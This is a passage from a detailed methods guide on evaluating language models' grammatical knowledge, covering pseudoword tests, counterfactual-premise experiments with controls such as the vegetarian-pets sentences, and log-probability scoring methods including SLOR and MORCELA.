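| Invented spelling | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
| New token, random values | 79.3 | 36.8 |
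| New token, near the average | 37.9 | 7.0 |

With invented spellings, T5 was no less accurate in the new context than in the familiar one. The spellings made sentences harder in both contexts, perhaps because T5 had to reproduce them in its output. The drop in the overall score is therefore not good evidence that T5 had relied on having seen "hedgehog" as an object.

Familiarity with the words still matters. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed that replacing words with invented ones sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining. The invented words were therefore not difficult in themselves.

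With random new tokens, by contrast, accuracy was 42.5 points lower in the new context. T5 could produce these tokens, since about 97% of its answers contained at least one. A smaller T5 without pretraining scored 75% overall on the same test, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%.

Kim and colleagues report that the harm grows with the amount of pretraining, but their results are irregular. Accuracy fell to 52% after 50 million tokens of pretraining, rose to 79% after 100 million and was 72% after a billion. The full T5 scored much lower, but it had also trained on a different collection of text, which may explain the difference. A low score with new tokens may thus reflect how a model handles an unusual embedding rather than which rules it has learned.

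### Sentences full of pseudowords

Sentences full of invented words are called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's 1871 poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) uses them to examine probing. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a language model's internal states, in this case the grammatical links between words. If it succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents sentence structure. But in ordinary sentences, the probe could also use meaning, for example by linking "dog" to "barked".

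Researchers took sentences from a treebank and replaced regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords of the same grammatical form, which kept the structure of each sentence intact. They trained two kinds of probe on the internal states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for ordinary sentences, then tested the probes on both the original and the altered sentences.

One probe predicted the links directly. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points on the pseudowords, but with BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline with no information about context.

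The other probe estimated how many links separate each pair of words. With BERT, its correlation was higher than that of a baseline that always guessed the most common structure for a sentence of that length, but the lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2, the probe did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes used meaning as well as syntax, but they make no claim about how much syntax the models had learned. They trained the probes only on real words, so the probes may have missed structure that the models did represent. A fairer test would train the probes on pseudowords too, but the researchers did not have enough of them.

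High accuracy would not have been conclusive either, because the probes predicted only which words are linked, not the direction or type of each link. The words of an *n*-word sentence can be linked into a single tree in *n*ⁿ⁻² ways, so a five-word sentence has 5³ = 125 possible trees. Including the direction of each link and its type, with 36 types in this treebank, raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion.

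Later work has been more favourable to probes. Arps and colleagues tested them in five languages on nonce sentences made of real words, and the probes kept most of their accuracy.

### Invented words with a meaning

Researchers can also define a pseudoword to test whether a model applies what it has learned about something familiar. This kind of test deliberately includes world knowledge.

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) starts with 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". It turns the 13,888 pairs about animals into tests of inheritance. A model should assign a higher probability to "can fly" as a description of a wug after "A wug is a robin" than after "A wug is a penguin".

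A model could pass this test by associating "robin" with flying and ignoring the wug. The researchers therefore added a distractor. Both versions now state that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and they differ only in whether the wug or the dax can fly. The order of the definitions also matters, as the predictions for three possible strategies show:

| Definitions before the conclusion | Inheritance | Association with "robin" | Choosing the name defined last |
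|---|---|---|---|
| Wug only | right | right | no preference |
| Dax, then wug | right | no preference | right |
| Wug, then dax | right | no preference | wrong |

The 22 models tested, all from 2022 or earlier, often succeeded without a distractor but did much worse with one. Larger models that predict the next word scored below 50% when the distractor came just before the conclusion. A preference for the name defined last would produce this pattern, whereas association with "robin" would only reduce accuracy to 50%. Averaging the results over the two orders could have hidden the pattern.

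Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) supplied the meaning indirectly in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. Four sentences showed that a "glempkit" is a container, for instance because someone rinses and corks it, or that a "tropmir" is a substance. Models then chose the more natural of two stories, one ending with "Then he sipped the glempkit" and the other with "Then he chipped the tropmir". The story about the glempkit should sound better, because English speakers readily use a container's name for its contents, as in "drink the bottle", but seldom use the contents' name for the container.

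Two people chose the expected option 94% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose it 75% of the time, compared with 90% when the nouns were real words, and GPT-4o-mini chose it 60% of the time, compared with 99%. Qwen3-32B, scored by surprisal, chose it 85% of the time, almost the same as with real words.

Bonial and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models can interpret an unfamiliar noun from its context. But the two stories also differ in their verbs and opening sentences, and a model may simply assign sipping a higher probability than chipping. A better design would combine each noun with each verb and measure the interaction.

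### Rules and constructions without familiar words

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models get meaning from constructions, sentence patterns that have a meaning of their own. In "N1 bought N2 a gift", where N1 and N2 stand for people, the pattern shows that N2 is the recipient. The model has to give a higher probability to a second sentence that names the right recipient than to one that names the wrong person. The set has about 43,000 such comparisons for nine constructions. In a sample of 896 comparisons, the majority of three people chose the intended answer 96.65% of the time.

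The researchers then used Wuggy to replace the content words of four constructions with pseudowords and tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell markedly on all four, to only slightly above 50%. They write that people, unlike models, do not show this decline, but they tested people only on the sentences with real words. Their evidence about how people handle pseudowords comes from a 2006 study by Edward Kako, in which people judged what sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" implied. That study shows that people can get some meaning from a construction alone, but not that they would answer these questions more accurately than Llama.

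Bonial and colleagues also tested whether models extend a restriction to new words. English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", though "the sleeping cat" is fine. "Afraid" and several other adjectives in "a-" behave like "asleep". The researchers replaced such pairs with invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming", and had models choose between placing the adjective before the noun and placing it after "was". The table gives the percentage of choices with the adjective before the noun, with human figures from a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg:

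| | Real, with "a-" | Real, other | Gap | Invented, with "a-" | Invented, other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 58 | 62 | 88 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 72.5 | 75 | 65 | −10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 35 | 70 | 57.5 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 85 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 50 | 7.5 |

The models avoided putting real adjectives in "a-" before a noun but did not clearly do the same with invented ones. People's preference also shrank by more than half for invented adjectives. With 40 items of each kind, the margin of error for a model's gap is about 20 points. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore compatible with the human gap, but those for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek are not.

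There are two other reasons for caution. Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences, whereas the models chose between two given sentences. Also, "blelming" looks like a verb form, so "the cat that was blelming" sounds natural, which could have hidden a difference.

The models could tell the two kinds of invented adjective apart almost perfectly when asked to. Bonial and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the category but did not apply the restriction. However, a model can sort these words by their first letter without connecting that letter to any rule about word order.

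A similar test with verbs gave a less negative result. English allows "sold her sister the document" but hardly "transported her sister the document". When the context showed that an invented verb meant selling, GPT-5.4 chose the pattern without "to" in 32.5% of cases, compared with 20% when it meant transporting. With real verbs, the figures were 37.5% and 15%. GPT-4o-mini also kept most of its preference when the verbs were invented, but the other models showed little or none. The paper's subtitle, *Models Coerce, but do not Preempt*, is therefore more general than its results support.

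### Recovering meaning from invented words

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) found that a surprising amount of a sentence's meaning can remain after pseudowords are substituted, although researchers use pseudowords on the assumption that they remove most of it. A program replaced the content words of a passage with pseudowords but kept endings, punctuation, numbers and words such as "the", "of" and "we". The same pseudoword always stood for the same word. Lupyan and Yang then asked models to translate the result into ordinary English.

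One passage began "At the ghybe of the swuint, we are haiveed to Wourge Phrear-gwurr". The model's version began "At the start of the story, we meet a man, Chow". The original, from an unpublished student essay, was about a film and its character Chow Mo-wan.

This example is much better than average. In the main test, GPT-5.1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, translated 150 passages averaging 557 tokens. An embedding model scored the translations' similarity to their originals at 0.59 on average, and to random passages of the same genre at 0.43. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that a middling score can mean either the right gist with wrong details or the reverse. So the results show that translations are usually closer to the original than chance would predict, but they don't show that models recover most of the meaning of a typical passage.

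Memory of the original text explains only some of the successes. The model completely recovered only one passage, from *Great Expectations*, which was in the training data. But in nine pairs of passages on the same topics, average similarity was 0.69 for texts from the training data and 0.61 for unpublished essays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results were on average just as good when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", which hid which words recurred. One passage explained that US federal law overrides state law, using medical device labels as an example. From the blanked version, the model correctly identified the topics as federal law, state law and labels, but it wrote about cigarette packages instead of medical devices. It had combined the sentence frames with knowledge of what such texts usually discuss.

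This is consistent with the weak performance on *CxMP*. Lupyan and Yang found that models without additional training as assistants could not do the task at all, and that assistants without extended reasoning did it badly. Llama 3.1, which did poorly with pseudowords in *CxMP*, does not use extended reasoning and had only a short context. A passage of several hundred words contains many more clues, and translations improved as the researchers added sentences.

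Pseudowords remove what a model has learned about particular words, but function words, endings and constructions still carry information about likely events, which can favour one answer. In "He lorped it on the molp", the construction suggests putting something somewhere. If the previous sentence is "There was nowhere else to leave the car", "lorped" probably means "parked". Similarly, "my wug and I" suggests that the wug is a person or a pet, which would favour "herself" over "itself" later in the sentence.

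### Checklist for using pseudowords

1. Choose the type of word to fit the claim. Spelled pseudowords are best for testing whether a model applies a rule to unfamiliar words. To remove the influence of spelling, use new tokens and repeat the test with several sets of initial values. In the small model that Oba and colleagues tested, the score on one kind of verb agreement had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across three random starts.
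2. Choose pseudowords with few neighbours. Lupyan and Yang allowed at most two. Remove names and words from well-known experiments, such as "wug" and "dax", and search the training text if it is available. Check the generator's output too, because Wuggy sometimes returns nothing.
3. Put the same pseudowords in every condition and rotate them across items. Check the token counts, and measure a real word where possible.
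4. Decide which endings the rule requires. If an ending could give away the answer by itself, also run a version without it.
5. Include the same items with real words, and test the pseudowords in a familiar context. If a model fails there too, the new word itself may be the problem.
6. Replace all the pseudowords with one neutral word and run the test again. If the model still prefers an answer that it should not be able to work out, the frame is giving it away.
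7. Give people the same items and the same task, with both real words and pseudowords, and compare how much each group's accuracy falls. If speakers of the language cannot do the task with pseudowords, a model's failure is no evidence that it lacks knowledge that they have.

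## Real words with neutral or false premises: counterfactual sentences worked through

A researcher can also keep ordinary words and change the facts a sentence assumes. In "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed them with cabbages", every word has its usual meaning, but the right ending contradicts what people know about cats. This is a counterfactual conditional, a sentence about what would follow if something false were true.

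Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used such sentences in three experiments. They tested models from 2022 and earlier, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth following in detail because each later experiment added a control that weakened the conclusion the previous one seemed to support.

### From reading experiments to a generator

Li and colleagues started with sentences psychologists had written for eye-tracking experiments. They took 128 from a 2008 study by Ferguson and Sanford, *Anomalies in Real and Counterfactual Worlds*. In one item, the premise "If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after" is followed by a sentence about a family feeding its cat carrots or fish. Another 96 came from Ferguson (2012), *Eye movements reveal rapid concurrent access to factual and counterfactual interpretations*. Those premises are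 false but ordinary, such as "If Joanne had remembered her umbrella, she would have avoided the rain". The reader then learns whether Joanne's hair was wet or dry when she got to school.

These totals are numbers of sentences. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/32 for the first set and 1/24 for the second, so the sets contain 32 and 24 items, as in the reading experiments.

To get more material, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of events in which one leads to the other, such as liking a food and receiving it. They put each pair into a template:

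If [subject 1] liked [object 1], [subject 2] would feed [subject 1] with [object 2].

Each slot had a list of nouns that suited the verb and fitted world knowledge. If the first object was "vegetables", for instance, the first subject had to be a meat-eater such as a cat, lion or tiger, so that the premise would be false. The program then varied the nouns, the modal verb and the tense. These are some of its changes to the sentence about cats and cabbages:

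| Part that changes | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| first subject | cats | dogs |
| first object | vegetarians | greens |
| second subject | families | breeders |
| modal verb | would | might |
| tense | were, would feed | had been, would have fed |

Filling slots automatically produced 10,720 sentences for the first two experiments and 12,960 for the third. It can also produce odd premises, such as "If cats were greens". The sentences are far from independent, because all the variants of this example rely on the same link between vegetarians and vegetables.

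### Experiment 1: a premise that contradicts world knowledge

The first experiment compared a false premise with a true one. For each item, the researchers checked which of two endings had the higher log-probability. The table gives the results for GPT-3 on the generated set, with the cat item as the example:

| Condition | First sentence | Second sentence | Right ending | "Cabbages" preferred (%) |
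|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. | Families would feed cats with … | cabbages | 71.3 |
| True premise | Because cats are carnivores, people love them. | Families would feed cats with … | fish | 2.5 |
| Target only | none | Families would feed cats with … | fish | 14.7 |

The target-only condition is a baseline that measures which ending the model prefers without a premise, whether because of world knowledge or because one word is more common. The false premise raised the preference for "cabbages" by 56.6 points from this baseline, to 71.3%, and the true premise lowered it by 12.2 points, to 2.5%. The baseline is needed to separate the effects of the two premises.

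GPT-3 seems able to set aside learned facts about cats and reason from the premise. The other four models preferred the right ending after a false premise in 34.2% to 66.9% of cases. They were the smallest versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet, so the comparison cannot show whether GPT-3 did better because of its size or its training.

But one context contains "vegetarians" and the other "carnivores", so a model that associates vegetarians with cabbages and carnivores with fish would produce the same pattern while ignoring "if". Ferguson and Sanford had controlled for this in their second experiment by putting both words in the real-world context: "Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians". The generated sentences in Experiment 1 lack that control.

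Li and colleagues also conclude that models follow a false premise more readily when they have stronger knowledge of the fact that it contradicts. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.61 to 0.91 across items between two numbers: the gap in log-probability between the endings without a premise, and the same gap after the false premise. As they describe it, both gaps are the log-probability of "cabbages" minus that of "fish". An invented example shows why this doesn't support the conclusion:

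| Item | Gap without a premise | Gap after the false premise | Ending preferred after the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −2 | fish (wrong) |
| B | −1 | +2 | cabbages (right) |

The two gaps rise together, but the model follows the premise only in item B, where its world knowledge is weaker. Unless the researchers reversed one of the subtractions, the correlation shows only that endings that are likely without a premise tend to stay likely with one. The comparison between models is no better evidence, because although GPT-3 had the clearest world knowledge and the best result, GPT-2 had the second clearest and ranked fourth of five.

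### Experiment 2: back to reality

The second experiment tested whether the word "vegetarians" alone could explain the result. It kept the false premise but returned to the real world in the next sentence:

| Condition | First sentence | Second sentence | Right ending | "Cabbages" preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. | Families would feed cats with … | cabbages | 71.3 |
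| Return to reality | If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. | In reality, families feed cats with … | fish | 28.0 |

"Vegetarians" appears in both conditions, so a model that relied only on this lexical cue should have preferred "cabbages" about equally often in each. GPT-3's preference fell by 43.3 points to 28.0%, so it must have used something else as well, though 28.0% is still almost twice its baseline of 14.7%. Among the other four models, the largest drop was 8.8 points, and BERT's preference rose by 5.2 points, so most of their apparent success in Experiment 1 could have come from the cue.

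This does not show that GPT-3 identified the premise as false. World knowledge again favours "fish", so a model could pass by ignoring the previous sentence whenever it encounters "In reality" and relying on world knowledge alone. The new version also changes "would feed" to "feed" and adds a word between "vegetarians" and the ending. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop.

### Experiment 3: pets instead of cats

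The third experiment replaced "cats" with "pets". Some pets eat fish and others eat cabbages, so world knowledge was meant to favour neither ending. "Vegetarians" now appeared after both "if" and "because", which left the grammar of the first sentence as the only guide to the right answer. The second sentence was the same in every condition: "In fact, people feed the pets with …". The table shows GPT-3's results, this time as the percentage of preferences for "fish":

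| Condition | First sentence | Right ending | "Fish" preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them. | fish | 47.6 |
| True premise | Because the pets are vegetarians, people love them. | cabbages | 32.2 |
| Target only | none | neither | 73.8 |

The difference between "if" and "because" is 15.4 points, smaller than the 68.8 points between the false and true premises in Experiment 1, but it is better evidence of linguistic competence because neither world knowledge nor the lexical cue can explain it. The other models showed differences of 0 to 9.1 points.

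"If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so it should make "fish" at least as likely as it was without a premise. Instead, the preference for "fish" fell from 73.8% at baseline to 47.6%. The word "vegetarians" apparently pushed GPT-3 towards "cabbages" more strongly than "if" pushed it towards "fish". Without the baseline, 47.6% would look like guessing rather than an effect of the premise.

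### Why the small and large sets disagreed

On the small set from Ferguson, GPT-3 did much better in Experiment 3. It preferred the ending that fits a false premise in 15 of 24 items (62.5%) after "if", 8 (33.3%) after "because" and 12 (50.0%) without a premise.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the lexical cues. In one item, Helen's bank balance would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and the model has to choose whether she was "worried" or "happy" when she checked it. "In credit" suggests she was happy, but "student loan" could suggest worry, so the cues may cancel out. In the generated items, by contrast, "vegetarians" always favours "cabbages", which is the wrong ending after "if".

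This explanation fits the baselines. On the small set, each premise moved GPT-3 from 50% in the right direction, but on the large set, both premises moved it towards "cabbages".

The small and large sets may agree more closely on the effect of grammar than they seem to. GPT-3 gave the right ending after both "if" and "because" in 29.2% of the small set, or seven items. The totals then imply that eight items got the ending for a false premise in both conditions, nine got the other ending in both, and none changed in the wrong direction. If the changes had been random, all seven would have gone the right way with a probability of 1 in 128. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 29-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so it is compatible with the 15-point difference on the large set. GPT-2 did not change its answer on any item.

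In Experiment 2, GPT-3 did better on the large set. Adding "In reality" reduced its preference for the ending that fits the false premise by 43.3 points on that set, but by only 12.5 points on the small set, from 22 to 18 of 32 items. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a difference this large. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from the distance between the cue and the ending. In the generated example, ten words separate "vegetarians" from the choice between "fish" and "cabbages", while in an item about cats that had developed language, only seven separate "say" from the choice between "meow" and "talk".

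The large set suggests nearly the opposite of what the small set alone would have suggested, which is that GPT-3 relied mainly on lexical cues in Experiment 2 and on grammar in Experiment 3.

### Conflicting cues, distance and tense

To test these explanations, Li and colleagues ran GPT-3 on another 10,000 items. They started with items from Experiment 3 for which the model had no strong preference in the target-only condition, where it chose "fish" in 42.5% of cases. They then added a cue for "fish" and varied its position. Each premise continued with "it would be very surprising" or "it was very surprising", and the next sentence was "In fact, people feed the pet with …".

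| Version | Beginning with "if" | "Fish" after "if" (%) | "Fish" after "because" (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items | If the pet had loved vegetables | 34.8 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Conflicting cue | If the pet had loved vegetables rather than meat | 48.5 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| Cue placed earlier | If instead of meat, the pet had loved vegetables | 28.5 | 33.8 | −5.3 |

With the more balanced items, the difference between "if" and "because" was about half as large as before. Adding "rather than meat" made "fish" more likely after both words, which confirms that a second cue can offset the first. But if balanced cues had helped GPT-3 use the grammar better, the difference should have grown, not shrunk. Conflicting cues can therefore explain why GPT-3 chose the right ending more often after "if" on the small set, but not why its answers depended more on the grammar, if they really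 did.

The premises may be part of the reason. A person who forgets her umbrella in the rain gets wet, so the false premise about Joanne practically determines the ending. The premise about pets constrains the ending less, since pets that are not vegetarians can still eat cabbages.

Placing "meat" earlier reduced the preference for "fish" in both conditions, as expected if a cue weakens with distance. But this change also made "vegetables" the more recent of the two foods and replaced "rather than" with "instead of". A cleaner test would keep the order and connective and add neutral words before the ending.

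Changing "feed" to "would feed" in the second sentence gave a clearer result. The sentence then continued the imaginary situation, so "cabbages" became the right ending. The preference for "fish" after "if" dropped from 34.8% to 14.0%, although the nouns were the same. This drop is stronger evidence than the 7.5-point difference between "if" and "because" that GPT-3 used a grammatical marker. It also suggests that the change from "would feed" to "feed" may have caused much of the drop in Experiment 2. Joining the two sentences with a comma had a smaller effect in the expected direction. Deleting "In fact" should have made "fish" less likely but left the figure almost unchanged, at 35.5%.

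### What the design leaves uncontrolled

The baseline of 73.8% shows that "pets" was not neutral for GPT-3. Many pets are cats and dogs, which rarely live on cabbages, and the two foods may also differ in how often they follow "feed". Using a general noun removes a specific fact, but the noun still has associations, which a test builder should measure.

The target-only baseline also has a weakness, because "in fact" normally responds to an earlier statement and the baseline has none. Adding a neutral first sentence of similar length, such as "We talked about the pets yesterday", would make the comparison fairer.

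Some of the generated texts are also strange. "If the pets were vegetarians, people would love them" suggests that people don't love them, so a reader would expect "In fact" to introduce something about people's feelings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that generating so many sentences made them less natural. People might not consistently choose the intended endings either.

The two-by-two design described earlier in connection with questions and gaps would solve the main problem. The researcher would use both "vegetarians" and "carnivores" after both "if" and "because":

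| First sentence begins | Right ending | Ending by association | Ending by a fixed preference for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the pets were vegetarians | fish | cabbages | fish |
| Because the pets are vegetarians | cabbages | cabbages | fish |
| If the pets were carnivores | cabbages | fish | fish |
| Because the pets are carnivores | fish | fish | fish |

A model that relies on association gets two right, and so does one that always prefers "fish". If *g* is the log-probability of "fish" minus that of "cabbages", the effect of the grammar is

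[g(if, vegetarians) − g(because, vegetarians)] − [g(if, carnivores) − g(because, carnivores)]

Suppose a model has a fixed preference of 1 for "fish", an association worth 3 in either direction, and an effect of grammar worth 1. The four values of *g*, from top to bottom, are −1, −3, 3 and 5. The model gets only two of the four right, the same as a model that ignores "if". But the formula gives [−1 − (−3)] − [3 − 5] = 4, because the fixed preference and the association cancel while the effect of grammar is counted once in each of the four conditions.

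### How people read the same kind of sentence

The original experiments show that world knowledge interferes with reading in people too. Ferguson and Sanford found that when readers first reached "carrots", they looked at it longer than at "fish" after an ordinary context, even if the previous sentence had supposed that cats were vegetarians. By the end of the sentence, "carrots" no longer caused any difficulty after the false premise. Readers can therefore understand a premise and still be briefly influenced by world knowledge.

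Ferguson removed world knowledge much as Experiment 3 did, by using premises that could easily be true. Readers looked back more often when the ending did not fit the facts implied by "if", so they had quickly worked out that Joanne forgot her umbrella. But they also spent longer at first on the correct ending, "wet". In the first experiment, "wet" appeared only after "if", so it might have taken longer because it was a less predictable word. The second experiment completed the design by adding "wet" after "because", where it clearly contradicted the premise. Readers spent even longer on the word there than they did after "if".

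These findings concern the course of reading, and a choice between two log-probabilities has no equivalent of a first glance followed by a correction.

### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models can often reason from premises that contradict what they know. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. It compared cases in which logic agreed with common belief with cases in which they conflicted:

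| Model | Logic and belief agree (%) | Logic and belief conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the larger Llama model, so size alone does not explain the differences. The comparison resembles Experiment 1 and has no neutral condition. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fuller design, with statements that fit common sense, contradict it or are nonsensical.

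Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) report a much worse result in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise repeated a known fact, 60–75% when it added a new one, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted a known one. In one contradictory example, the model is told that excessive rain causes deserts to expand and is asked whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. It has to accept the false premise and combine it with a true fact about deserts.

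This is harder than choosing between cabbages and fish, but the comparison is less controlled. Each kind of premise comes with its own questions, which may differ in difficulty. The premise about deserts also does not rule out the ordinary effects of heavy rain on a cactus. Asking the same question after every kind of premise would show how much the contradiction matters.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, came closer to the control that "pets" was meant to provide. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. A program then made ten versions of each introduction, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping sums correct and events in order. The model had to answer from the text, and the real and invented versions required the same reasoning.

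Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of questions correctly with the real facts and 92.30% with the invented ones. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts. On those whose answers stayed the same, it fell by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. All nine models lost accuracy on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their errors on those questions came from giving the real fact in place of the invented one.

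Familiarity therefore helps, but direct recall explains few of the failures. Unfamiliar names may themselves be harder to handle, as with the pseudowords in the previous section. This is supported by the fact that all nine models also lost accuracy on questions that only required finding the answer in the text, though three of the drops could be due to chance.

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the facts. Accuracy was lowest when about half were invented and partly recovered when all were. A text that mixes real and invented facts can conflict with what a model learned in training, which a wholly invented text mostly cannot do. The first kind corresponds to opposed items and the second to neutral ones, so a builder who replaces only the most obvious names may make a test harder instead of more neutral.

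Lexical cues can mislead models even when researchers compare probabilities. The hardest condition of *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* paired "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer could conceivably issue a ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. All 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did no better than chance on pairs of this kind, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

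In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested whether context can make an unusual event more likely than a usual one. In some items, Mary tells a friend what she "did" or what she "dreamt". In others, she is a "boring" or "surprising" person who digs a hole with a shovel or a fork. The "dreamt" and "surprising" contexts made the unusual words more probable on average, but the usual words remained more probable in all nine models.

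This is consistent with the result with cats. "Vegetarians" suggests a particular kind of food, while a surprising person might dig with a fork, a spoon or many other things. Each of these can become more probable while "shovel" remains more probable than any of them.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to rate how expected each word was, and they report that the order did reverse, except in one type of context. But the two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored each word by how far the context moved its rating from a baseline without the context. If the rating for "fork" rose from 5 to 40 and the rating for "shovel" fell from 90 to 60, their measure would show a reversal, although "shovel" would still have the higher rating. A baseline can show how much a premise changed a model's expectations, but researchers also need to report which ending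 the model rated higher.

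## Scoring the model's answers

A language model returns probabilities, and the researcher has to turn them into right and wrong answers. There are several ways to do this, and they can disagree about the same item. Take the texts about vegetarian pets, which finish with "In fact, people feed the pets with …". The right ending is "fish" if the first sentence begins with "if" and "cabbages" if it begins with "because". Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities:

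| Text | Words before the ending | Ending | Full stop | Total | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If … fish. | −48.0 | −4.0 | −1.2 | −53.2 | 21 |
| If … cabbages. | −48.0 | −6.0 | −0.5 | −54.5 | 22 |
| Because … fish. | −45.0 | −4.6 | −1.2 | −50.8 | 20 |
| Because … cabbages. | −45.0 | −5.1 | −0.5 | −50.6 | 21 |

In this example, "cabbages" is two tokens, "cab" and "bages". The model gives "bages" a probability close to 1 after "cab", so the second token adds only −0.1.

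### Four scores for one item

The researcher can use the total, the log-probability of the ending alone (the critical word), or the average per token. Another common score, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, corrects for word frequency as well as length:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here *p* is the total log-probability, ℓ is the number of tokens, and *u* is the total log-probability based only on how common each token is, ignoring context. For the example, suppose the log-frequencies are −9 for "fish", −11 for "cab", −14 for "bages" and −3 for the full stop, and those of the words before the ending add up to −117 with "if" and −110 with "because".

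The next table shows the "fish" version's score minus the "cabbages" version's score. The difference should be positive after "if" and negative after "because".

| Score | After "if" | After "because" | Right answers | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +1.3 | −0.2 | both | 1.5 |
| Critical word | +2.0 | +0.5 | "if" only | 1.5 |
| Average per token | −0.06 | −0.13 | "because" only | 0.07 |
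| SLOR | −0.50 | −0.60 | "because" only | 0.10 |

The full stop makes the total score and the critical word's score give different results after "because". A text can easily continue after "fish", for example with "oil", so a full stop is less likely there than after "cabbages". The critical word's score measures the probability the model gives to that word coming next, while the total measures the probability it gives to the complete text.

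The average per token favours "cabbages" because the predictable "bages" raises it. SLOR favours the word even more because it fully compensates for rarity, and both pieces of the word are rare.

The difference between conditions has the same direction for all four scores. It is identical for the total and the critical word, because each ending's full stop contributes equally after "if" and "because" and so cancels. A difference of 1.5 means that the odds of "fish" against "cabbages" are e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as high after "if" as after "because".

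The researcher should choose the score before running the test. Scoring only the critical word works well when the sentences are identical up to that word and the rule being tested applies there. When the sentences differ earlier, as in "The key/keys to the cabinets are rusty", the total score for the whole sentence includes the effect of that difference on all the later words.

Models such as BERT, which fill in blanks, need a different procedure. The program hides one token at a time, has the model predict it from the rest of the sentence, and adds up the log-probabilities. But if "cabbages" is split into "cab" and "bages" and the program hides only "cab", the visible "bages" makes "cab" easy to predict and inflates the score. Popa and colleagues therefore also hid the later tokens of the same word.

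### Corrections for length and frequency

In 2017 Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin compared several scores with people's ratings of single sentences, and SLOR gave the best match. They used older models, and SLOR assumes that every model needs the same correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested this assumption with a more flexible formula, MORCELA:

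MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

The value of β (beta) sets the strength of the frequency correction. A positive γ (gamma) raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is the same as SLOR.

The researchers took 1,450 sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that people had rated from 1 to 7. They estimated β and γ separately for each of the Pythia and OPT models, which had up to 30 billion parameters. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the ratings of sentences left out of the estimation.

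For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.33 higher than plain log-probability's and up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. The highest correlation expected was 0.86, the correlation between the ratings of two halves of the raters. MORCELA closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and this maximum.

The best β was below 1 for every Pythia model, and γ was always positive, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, apparently because they are better at predicting rare words from context. Most of the improvement came from γ, and adjusting β alone brought little or none.

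MORCELA is useful for comparing models with people, but it requires human ratings to set β and γ. Both formulas also require token frequencies, which are hard to get when a company keeps its training text private. For OPT, Tjuatja and colleagues estimated these frequencies from text that the largest model they tested had generated.

Corrections can also change the results on matched pairs, as Popa and colleagues found on their 508 hand-written Romanian items:

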